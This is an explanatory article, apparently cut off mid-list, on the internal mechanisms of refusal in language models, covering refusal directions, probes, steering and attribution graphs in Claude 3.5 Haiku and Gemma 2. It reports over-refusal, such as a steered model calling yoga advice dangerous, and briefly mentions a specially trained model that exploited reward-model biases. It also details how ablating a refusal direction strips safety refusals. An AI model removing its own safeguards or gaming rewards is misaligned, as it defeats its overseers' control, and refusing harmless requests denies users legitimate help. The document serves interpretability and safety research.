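# What triggers refusal inside language models: specific people, groups and substances, or general notions of harm

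## What happens inside a language model when it refuses

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. A refusal is a response that declines the user's request, and an over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. The model computes both in the same way as any other answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, can record those computations as they run and change them partway through.

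Suppose one user asks a chat model how to make sarin, a nerve agent, and another asks how to make a neighbour seriously ill without anyone finding out why. A well-trained model refuses both. It could refuse the first because of the word "sarin" alone, which seldom appears in innocent requests for instructions. The second request names no substance, weapon or particular person, and almost all of its words are ordinary on their own, so the refusal has to depend on what they mean together. Does the same thing inside the model trigger both refusals, and if so, what is it?

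### Tokens, layers and features

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it:

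vector after a layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, so at any depth it equals the token's original vector plus everything added so far. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens after the user's request mark the start of the assistant's turn. The last tokens before the answer are called the decision position. The whole request is available there, the first word of the answer comes next, and researchers can detect refusal most clearly there.

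The numbers in these vectors, the model's activations, mean little individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts, such as chemical weapons or the French language. The further an activation extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this picture as a useful approximation, since some concepts have curved or more complicated shapes.

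A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds features without anyone naming them beforehand. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of entries from a large dictionary of directions, with few entries active at once. Its training penalises the rebuilding error and the total strength of the active entries. Researchers then label each entry from the texts that activate it most. A known fault, important for questions about refusal, is that a general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. On the sarin request, the "sarin" entry might activate without the "harm" entry, even though the model represents both.

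Researchers often use three more tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Steering means adding a direction or feature to the activations, and ablation means removing one, both to see how the model's behaviour changes.

### The refusal direction

In 2024 a group of researchers found that one direction was enough to switch refusal off and on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at each marker token after the instruction. For each layer and position they took the difference between two averages:

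r = μ − ν

Here μ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the mean over the harmless ones. Subtracting ν from μ gave one candidate vector for each pair of layer and token position. The researchers tested the candidates by adding them to the model's activations and removing them. Adding a vector had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave the model's output on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. The vector also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a direction near the end might encode only the opening words of a refusal, such as "I cannot". From the candidates that passed, the researchers kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B.

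A refusal direction, then, is a direction in the residual stream that causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed. The two operations are

adding: x′ = x + r

removing: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where x is an activation, r̂ is r shrunk to length 1, and r̂ · x is the amount of x that lies along it. Arditi and colleagues added r at the one layer it came from, and removed r̂ at every layer; both operations covered all token positions.

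Suppose a toy model has two-dimensional activations, which average (4, 5) for harmful instructions and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the activation's component along r̂ exceeds 4.

- A harmful request arrives at (6, 3). Its amount along r̂ is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, so the model refuses. Removing the direction subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (2.4, −1.8). The amount is now 0.6 × 2.4 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0, and the model complies.
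- A harmless request arrives at (2, 1), with an amount of 2, and the model answers it. Adding r moves it to (5, 5), with an amount of 7, and the model refuses.

In both cases, the part of the vector at right angles to r̂ stays the same (3 for the harmful request, 1 for the harmless one), so it can still hold other information about the request, such as its topic or language.

The real models behaved much like the toy one. Without intervention, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a test set that spans ten kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and physical harm. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and write unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse ordinary instructions. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous. Removing the direction lowered scores on standard tests of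 knowledge and reasoning by less than 1% on average, not counting a test of truthfulness, on which every model did worse. Removal was less effective in some settings. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B without its refusal direction gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines.

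This result identifies a late step in the process that triggers refusal but leaves the earlier steps unexplained. The harmful set mixed many kinds of request, and averaging over them removed whatever was particular to each. The harmful and harmless sets also differed in vocabulary and topic, so r may reflect those differences as well as harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that r might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that has a simple name. Barez and colleagues point out that finding one effective direction does not rule out others, and later work did find more. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and other researchers separated the representation of harm from that of refusal.

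The paper prints a random sample of five of its harmful instructions, which cover break-ins, assault, phishing, a computer virus and cheating in exams. None names a particular person, place or substance, so a model can evidently refuse without one. But the sample is full of words like "assault" and "virus", so it doesn't show whether those words triggered the refusals.

### Four candidate triggers

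What pushes an activation along the refusal direction could be any of four things, from the most superficial to the most abstract.

An alarming word, such as "kill", is one associated with harm, regardless of what the request containing it means. If alarming words trigger refusal, a model might refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program as well as one about murder.

An entity is a particular person, group, place, event, substance or device that a request mentions, such as sarin. An entity trigger depends on slightly more than spelling, because the model has to connect an entity's name, synonyms or chemical formula to the same stored information.

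A harm category, such as fraud, weapons or hate speech, covers many entities and requests. A model that relies on categories could refuse a request about an unfamiliar nerve agent once it classifies the substance as a chemical weapon.

General harm is the harmfulness that requests from different harm categories share. The sarin request and a request for a phishing message would both have it, though they have almost nothing else in common.

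All four may be present in one model, and they may form a chain in which the word activates the entity, the entity activates the category, and the category activates a general representation of harm that feeds the refusal direction. An alarming word could also trigger refusal directly. The question is how much each contributes, and for which requests.

### A list of forbidden items or a test for harm

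One hypothetical model refuses any request that contains an item from its list of many thousands of forbidden words and entities, such as "sarin" and "kill". A second hypothetical model, which has no list, computes what a helpful answer would enable and refuses if the result would be harmful.

| Request | Model with a list | Model with a general test for harm |
|---|---|---|
| How to make sarin | refuses | refuses |
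| How to make a new nerve agent that is not on the list | complies | refuses |
| How to make a neighbour ill without anyone finding out | complies | refuses |
| How hospitals treat sarin poisoning | refuses | complies |
| How to kill a frozen computer program | refuses | complies |

A model that refuses based on a list of specific people, groups and substances would look the same on familiar harmful requests as one that refuses based on a general notion of harm. Both would get a perfect score on a safety evaluation made up of well-known dangerous topics, and a developer could keep the first model's score perfect by extending its list after every failure. The two models would differ on new items, paraphrases, and harmless uses of listed words. A list lets through harm that it does not name and blocks harmless requests that contain an entry.

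A model that tests for harm in general can recognize a new nerve agent as dangerous only if it has some information about what the substance does. When a real model complies with a request about an obscure poison, two explanations therefore fit equally well. The model may rely on a list of substances that omits the poison, or it may test for harm but lack information about what the poison does.

Training can produce something like a list of words that trigger refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this with 256 harmful training requests and five common risky words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). The researchers made five versions of the training data, one for each word. In each version, only the roughly 51 answers to requests containing that word explicitly stated a refusal; the other answers gave reasons without such a statement. The researchers then tested the trained models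 on 250 harmless requests that sounded harmful, 50 for each word. Each model complied less often with harmless requests that contained its own word, while its compliance with the others stayed largely the same. About fifty examples were therefore enough to tie refusal to a word. However, the researchers deliberately built this pattern into the data, so the experiment doesn't show how far ordinary safety training does the same.

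Real models could fall between these extremes. A model could check requests against a list of harm categories instead of a list of words. It would then handle a new poison or a paraphrase quite well, and would fail only on a kind of harm that its training never covered. A model could also combine a general test for harm with a few words or names that override it.

### Three tests

Experimenters can tell the candidates apart by changing one thing at a time.

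One test uses minimal pairs, two prompts that differ in only one element, in this case the entity. The replacement determines what the pair can show. Replacing sarin with aspirin removes both the name and the harm, so a change from refusal to compliance is consistent with every candidate trigger. Replacing one person or demographic group with another can leave the harm roughly unchanged. If the model then refuses one version and answers the other, something associated with the particular entity caused the difference.

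Another test rewords a harmful request to remove every alarming word. If the model still refuses, those words were not necessary for the refusal. The reverse test keeps an alarming word in a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Paraphrases tend to be longer or odder than the original, so the model may misunderstand them. A drop in refusals after rewording can therefore occur because the model was matching a list of specific terms, or because it checks for harm in general but misunderstood the new request.

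Experimenters can also intervene on the representation, changing the model's activations while keeping the prompt fixed. They can ablate a feature for a substance and see whether the refusal goes away, or steer with a feature for general harm during a harmless request and see whether a refusal appears. This is the most direct of the three tests, but Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may alter several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

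### Why a probe is not enough

A probe that detects harm accurately doesn't show that the model refuses because of harm. In the toy model, harmful requests averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Suppose the model now refuses whenever the first number exceeds 2.5 and ignores the second. A probe that uses only the second number, with a threshold of 3, still separates the two averages. If the second number is then set to zero for every request, the probe classifies them all as harmless, but the model refuses exactly the same requests as before.

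Networks do carry information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, a 2020 study of artificial language tasks, found that models encode linguistic properties incidentally, and that a probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what a model relies on.

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect harm in the activations of eight chat models. They then applied the frozen probes to 138 versions of those models that had been trained further on harmless data, which often weakens refusal. At the last token of the request, the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Models also represent harm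 before any safety training. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models before and after post-training and found that harm was already readable in each one beforehand and did not become systematically more readable afterwards.

A probe may also have learned something other than the property it is named after. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on an independent set of prompts. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were responding partly to wording rather than to harm.

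Only an intervention can show which of the features a probe reads also affect the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma 2 9B and a probe for truth instead of harm. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the features high on both lists.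 These results cover one model and one property, and the numbers for harm could differ.

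## Dangerous substances and weapons in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the proposed chain from word to entity to harm category to general harm in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper examines in detail how the model refused a request for an advertisement recommending the use of two cleaning products together and a request for instructions on making a bomb. The word "bomb" names the dangerous object in the second request, but the advertisement request contains no alarming word, and recognizing the danger requires a little knowledge of chemistry.

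### How an attribution graph works

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, first built a replacement model, a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features replace the MLP neurons. Its main component is a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstructing an activation, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can also contribute directly to later layers. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

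The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers added error nodes, which supply whatever the features got wrong. They also copied the attention patterns from the original model and held them fixed. With both adjustments, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Fixing the attention patterns also lets the influences on a feature add up in a simple way:

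contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

input to B = sum of the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes

An attribution graph shows how much features and other nodes contribute to one another for one prompt, from the tokens of the request up to a word of the answer. For example, a "harmful request" feature might receive 5 from a feature for poisonous gas, 2 from a feature for requests, −1 from a feature for housework and 0.5 from an error node. Its input is then 6.5, most of it from the poisonous gas feature. Because a full graph is too large to read, the researchers removed the parts with little influence on the output and grouped features of similar meaning and role by hand.

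The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model and checked whether the rest of the computation responded as expected from the graph. In their introductory example, they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which suggests it had used the state as an intermediate step.

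Some of these checks provide weaker evidence than others because the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the effects on features before that layer match the graph's direct connections. They therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's output, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. They also chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so the results couldn't influence those choices.

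The graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes.

### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach alone or ammonia alone, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. A model with a list of forbidden substances could reproduce this behaviour only if the list included the pair as a separate entry.

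To see how the model got from the pair to the refusal, the researchers built a graph that traced back from the first word of its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's training taught it to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the word "I" is a good stand-in for the decision to refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists these main groups of features:

- features for the words in the request, such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia"
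- features for the dangers of mixing bleach with ammonia or with related household products, such as vinegar
- features that mark the text as a conversation in which a human asks and an assistant answers
- a refusal chain, in which "harmful request" features activate "assistant should refuse" features, which in turn activate features for opening a refusal with "I"
- features for an assistant warning a user, which the assistant and refusal features normally hold back

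The danger features and the conversation features both feed into the refusal chain. The researchers say the boundaries between the groups in that chain are fuzzy.

They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to minus two or minus three times their original values, which is more drastic than switching them off. After each change, they recorded the model's most likely reply.

| Group suppressed | Effect on other features | Reply |
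|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the chemicals | The refusal chain and the warning features weaken | The requested advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the danger features stay active | Something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and assistant conversation | The refusal features weaken and stop holding back the warning features | An immediate warning |

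Suppressing the danger features changed the model's behaviour the most, making it do what the user had asked. The warning appeared later because the researchers had left the words "bleach" and "ammonia" untouched in the model's reply. This refusal therefore required specific knowledge about the two substances.

When the "harmful request" features were suppressed, the model still represented the danger and wrote about it, but it no longer refused. In this case, the model needed both knowledge of the particular danger, which made it cautious, and a general notion of harm, which turned that caution into a refusal.

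Arditi and colleagues left open what their refusal direction represented. Based on this experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such directions may represent harm in general rather than the assistant's refusal itself. They also raise the possibility that Claude 3.5 Haiku had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, so stopping a refusal required a change at an earlier step.

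Nothing in the request suggests that the user wants to hurt anyone, and they may not know about the gas. If the researchers' label is right, the "harmful request" features respond to the consequences of an answer, even without any sign of bad intent. A warning would arguably serve the user better than a refusal, and the model had warning features available. The researchers suspect that the other features suppress these warning features because training pushed the model strongly towards its standard refusal.

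### The word "bomb" and the request to make one

When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses and suggests that anyone struggling with violent thoughts should talk to a counsellor or a trusted person. The attribution graph for this refusal has more steps than the one for the advertisement:

the word "bomb" → bombs and weapons → making a bomb → requests about dangerous weapons → harmful requests and refusal → "I"

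At the third step, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Features for requests and for a conversation with an assistant contribute just before the general "harmful request" features activate.

This is close to the chain from word to entity to harm category to general harm, but it adds a feature between the entity and the category for doing something with the entity, in this case making it. The graph for bleach and ammonia goes from the specific danger to harmful requests in general, without a separate group for a harm category such as poisons. The researchers simplified both graphs heavily, so the missing step may only reflect how they grouped the features.

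When a user directly asks how to make a bomb, the refusal could be triggered by the mention of a bomb or by the request to make one. Lindsey and colleagues separated the two with a prompt that hid the word "bomb". The model wrote the word in its own reply without refusing at that point, although it refused later.

When the word appeared, features for explosives and for a request for instructions were active, but features for making a bomb were not yet active. The harmful-request features were weak, with the two most plausible candidates reaching only about 30% and 10% of their peak activation on the direct question. The researchers explained that the model represented the topic and the request for instructions separately because attention had failed to combine them.

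The researchers tested this by steering at the word "bomb" in the reply. When they activated a "make a bomb" feature at ten times the level it reached later in the same reply, the harmful-request features rose to 70% of their level on the direct question. The probability that the model would open with "I", the start of a refusal, was 85%. They then tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts, at a range of strengths. Even when these were set to 50 times their normal level, the harmful-request features reached only 22% of their level on the direct question. The probability of an immediate refusal rose from almost nothing to 6%, and refusal never became the most likely outcome.

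The comparison is somewhat uneven because the "make a bomb" feature has fewer steps between it and refusal. The general features also came from early layers, and other features for bombs might have had more influence. But the weak effect of the general features is informative even without the comparison. If mentioning a bomb were enough to trigger refusal, a huge increase in the representation of bombs should have made the model refuse. The increase had a small effect, so the representation of bombs contributes something, but it needed to be combined with a representation of what the user wanted done with the bomb.

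The model could detect a dangerous request in text it had written itself. Later in the reply, once it had restated the request in its own words, the features for making a bomb rose to about 80% of their level on the direct question and activated harmful-request features. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the missing refusal, which is that harmful-request features respond mostly to text written by the user and the model had written this word itself.

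Even then, the probability that the model would start to refuse was only about 5%. It was partway through a sentence and was much more likely to continue it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, like the retrained models that Cao and colleagues studied, could therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. Whether it refused depended on the harmful-request features and on where it was in its reply when they became active.

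If the chain is right, a question that mentions bombs without asking how to make one, such as how police robots defuse them, should activate the features for bombs but not those for making a bomb, and the model should answer it. If the model refused, it would have a shortcut from the word to the refusal. The 6% result makes a strong shortcut from these features unlikely on this prompt, but it doesn't rule one out for other words.

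### From specific harms to "harmful request" features

The two cases might have little in common beyond their last steps. To find out whether the same structure holds for other harms, the researchers used the transcoder's global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature influences every other feature regardless of the prompt. They started from a general "harmful request" feature and traced its connections backwards. Many of the features that fed it represented specific harms or categories of harm, and the published examples are assassination, criminals and blackmail. These features respond to ordinary text about their subject as well as to conversations with an assistant.

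The researchers followed the connections forward to refusal features in later layers. To check this picture against actual requests, they built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusal, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and these were also strongly connected to one another in the global weights.

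The influential features fell into two connected groups. Features in the first group each respond to a particular dangerous concept, such as a backdoor that lets a hacker into a computer system, and activate mostly on text like the model's pretraining data. They feed into a second group of more general features, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually when a human asks an assistant for something inappropriate. These general features often activate on the line breaks between the request and the assistant's turn, next to the decision position.

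This result is better evidence for a general notion of harm than either case study. A feature that is influential for one bomb request might be a mislabeled weapons feature, but that explanation is less plausible if the feature stays influential across 200 varied prompts. The result is also evidence against the idea that the model has a separate list for each harm, each triggering refusal on its own.

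Even so, the researchers concluded that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than one linear test that divides requests into harmful and harmless. When they looked at what the several dozen features add to the model's activations, they found that the features cluster weakly into several groups by meaning. They compare the structure to a funnel, in which many detectors for specific harms feed a few general notions of harm or sensitivity, which then trigger one or more standard forms of refusal. They leave open whether the funnel narrows to a single yes-or-no choice or keeps separate directions for different reasons to refuse, such as violence and political sensitivity.

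The width of this funnel affects how the model responds to new kinds of harm. If everything passes through one narrow representation of harm, a new danger only has to connect to it to trigger a refusal. If many separate representations lead to refusal, a danger that resembles none of the familiar ones could fail to activate any of them. The global weights don't show which is the case, and the researchers found the global connections harder to interpret than the graphs for single prompts.

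### Did fine-tuning connect the harms?

Lindsey and colleagues propose that the refusal mechanism develops over two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and so learns about many distinct kinds of harm, because books and websites discuss poisons, fraud and assassination. Fine-tuning, which turns the model into an assistant, then combines what it learned about these harms into general "harmful request" features, which trigger refusal.

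If this is right, fine-tuning can use a limited number of example refusals to connect refusal to what the model already knows about dangerous things, without teaching it about each one. The model might then refuse a request about a poison that never appeared in the examples, if it learned during pretraining that the substance is poisonous. It would still fail to refuse requests involving a harm whose features fine-tuning never connected to refusal.

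Features for specific harms activate mostly in texts like the pretraining data, while features for harmful requests activate mostly in conversations between a human and an assistant. This pattern is evidence for the hypothesis, which predicts it. But the researchers observed it in the finished model, and where a feature activates doesn't show when the model learned it. A feature could have formed in pretraining and become tied to conversations afterwards.

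The researchers also report that dictionaries of features trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. A dictionary's training data determine which of the model's features it can learn, but they don't change the model. Internet text contains few examples of an assistant turning down a harmful request, so a dictionary trained on it would learn few refusal features even if the model had plenty. The result shows that refusal features are seldom active in ordinary text. It doesn't compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so although it fits the hypothesis, it would also fit a model whose refusal features formed in pretraining and were rarely active there.

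A separate experiment in the same paper shows that a model can link concepts from documents to the assistant. The experiment used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned from fictional documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training had then led it to exploit those biases. One feature represented the biases described in the documents. It activated on all 100 short prompts when the researchers formatted them as conversations with an assistant, but on only one without that format. The researchers think fine-tuning probably created this link. Because the experiment studied a different behaviour in a specially trained model, it does not show that such links explain refusal.

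Work on other models supports the claim about pretraining more strongly than the claim about fine-tuning. Weng and colleagues found that harm is readable before post-training, as one would expect if pretraining supplies the knowledge. For fine-tuning, Lindsey and colleagues cite research in which several safety-training methods introduced a transformation that applies specifically to unsafe inputs.

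A post titled *Base LLMs refuse too* suggests otherwise. It reports that base models, which have had only pretraining, sometimes refuse as well. The researchers used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to extract a refusal direction from a base model and another from its chat version, following the method of Arditi and colleagues. They then applied each direction separately, often to the other model. If base models already refuse, fine-tuning cannot have built the whole connection from harm to refusal. It may strengthen a weak connection and make it reliable. Base models could have learned the weak connection from chatbot conversations in their pretraining text, or from the many human refusals there.

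Tracing the same requests in a model before and after its safety training would test the wiring hypothesis directly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes attribution graphs that contain only what differs between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The graphs leave out the base model's own computation, though the new features still affect one another and the output through it. The method was used on models trained to reason, but it could also be applied to safety training. If the hypothesis is right, the graph for a refusal should contain new features for harmful requests and for refusing, but hardly any for bombs or chloramine.

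### Limits of the graphs

Both case studies come from prompts on which the method worked. The researchers describe them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in particular examples and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are. They also found most prompts activate several pathways at once, so the chain for the bomb request may be one of several routes to the same refusal.

The most serious gap for research on refusal is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain how the model arrived at them. When the word "bomb" was hidden and the model did not refuse, the researchers attributed this to attention failing to bring the topic and the request together. The steering result also depended on attention, since activating the "make a bomb" feature produced a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change in response. The graphs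 therefore omit part of the mechanism that turns a dangerous topic into a dangerous request.

The method is also weakest for unfamiliar substances. A transcoder can show a computation only if it has learned the relevant features, and it is less likely to have learned features for obscure things. On prompts about obscure entities or in disguised language, error nodes, which nobody can interpret, dominate the graph. Bleach, ammonia and bombs are all familiar. A little-known nerve agent would better test whether a model relies on a list of specific substances or on a general notion of harm, but its attribution graph would probably be uninformative. Failures to refuse are also hard to study, because the graphs trace only active features, and a model may fail to refuse because a feature stayed inactive.

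A graph can also be wrong about the original model. In the same paper's study of questions about unknown people, strengthening a feature that the graph linked to refusal did not make the model refuse. Such mismatches were uncommon in the case studies, but they are a reason to trust the suppression and steering results more than the graph's arrows.

All of this evidence on refusal comes from one 2024 model, and the researchers themselves ask how far its mechanisms apply to other models. Later work uses parts of the approach. *CRaFT* (2026) uses attribution graphs to select refusal features by their influence rather than by how active they are, including on prompts close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* looks in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for features whose ablation turns a refusal into compliance.

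## Names of known and unknown people

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball". When the user asks the same question about Michael Batkin, whom the model does not recognize, it apologizes and says it cannot find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The two questions differ only in the surname, which shows that a name can determine whether a model answers even when the answer would be harmless.

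This complicates any experiment that swaps one person for another in a harmful request. If a model refuses one version and answers the other, it may be treating the two people differently, or it may just have less information about one of them.

### Declining by default

Outside a conversation format, the model guesses. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the start of a sentence about the sport Michael Batkin plays, and it continued with pickleball. This is a reasonable prediction because such a sentence in ordinary text is likely to end with the name of a sport. Fine-tuning discourages guessing when the model acts as an assistant, and the researchers used attribution graphs to find out how.

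In the graph for the Batkin question, features for sports make the model more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. The "can't answer" features activate on text in which an assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information. Features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant activate them directly, so the model seems to decline by default. "Unknown name" features also favor declining. The words of the name and a general feature for first names activate them, which suggests that they too are on by default whenever a name appears.

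On the Jordan question, features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, and these suppress the "can't answer" features. Roughly:

input to "can't answer" = conversation format + unknown name − known entity and known answer

With invented numbers, the Batkin question might give 4 + 2 − 0 = 6, which is enough for a refusal, and the Jordan question might give 4 + 0 − 5 = −1, which leaves the features inactive. Recognizing the entity prevents a refusal here, whereas it helped to cause one in the bomb request.

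Most of the interventions fit this account. When the researchers activated the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Unexpectedly, activating the unknown-name features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal. Perhaps the features for Jordan were still strong enough to suppress the refusal, or perhaps the unknown-name features matter less than the graph suggests. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts relative to their normal activation to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

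The same circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. It declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Claude study. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were weakly active for Karpathy, while none of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Suppressing the known-answer features on the Karpathy question strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal, while activating them on the Batson question made the model invent an answer. The known-answer features evidently respond to a familiar name even when the model doesn't know the answer.

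### Known-entity and unknown-entity features in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features of this kind in Gemma 2, a family of open models. They collected almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs and tested whether the models could give correct facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

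They then ran sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the last token of each entity's name. For every feature in every layer, they calculated

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that activates on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown-entity features. The researchers ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity, to find general features rather than, say, a detector for famous films. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The most general features were also in the middle layers.

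The best known-entity feature activates on "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and the best unknown-entity feature activates on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The words in the false film title are as ordinary as those in the real one, so the features do not merely detect rare words. Ferrando and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07 at most) between the features and how predictable each token was in a large sample of web text. They checked this because a model can more easily predict the end of a famous name, so the features might have been detecting predictability.

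The researchers had found the features in the base model, but the features also changed how often the chat model refused. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, for each type of entity:

- Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100%.
- Steering with the known-entity feature lowered them slightly.
- Changing the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown-entity direction lowered them a great deal.

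Steering with the unknown-entity feature also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player, an effect that Lindsey and colleagues could not produce in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steering was strong, however, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effect was also inconsistent across steering strengths. When asked where a little-known player was born, the model made up a birthplace without steering and declined to answer with moderate steering, but at one higher setting it described him as a professional soccer player. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

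Steering with the unknown-entity feature may cause refusals partly because it keeps the model from retrieving what it knows. In later layers, some attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt. This steering made those heads attend less to the name, even for famous entities, while steering with the known-entity feature made them attend more.

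These results support a version of the wiring hypothesis for refusals due to ignorance. Pretraining produced features that track whether the model recognizes an entity, and fine-tuning seems to have connected them to refusal. The evidence is more direct than it is for refusals of harmful requests, because features from the base model change the chat model's refusals.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that could catch errors like the one about Karpathy. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they searched the tokens after the question for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best feature distinguished questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong about 73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These tokens therefore carry some information about the coming error, although the model answers anyway.

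### Refusing from ignorance and refusing from harm

A refusal from ignorance and a refusal from harm often begin with the same words. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether they also share a mechanism. They wrote sets of four matched prompts, such as requests for the phone number of

- a character in a novel, which the model cannot know
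- a named resident of the user's building, which would invade someone's privacy
- the Library of Congress
- the management office of the user's building

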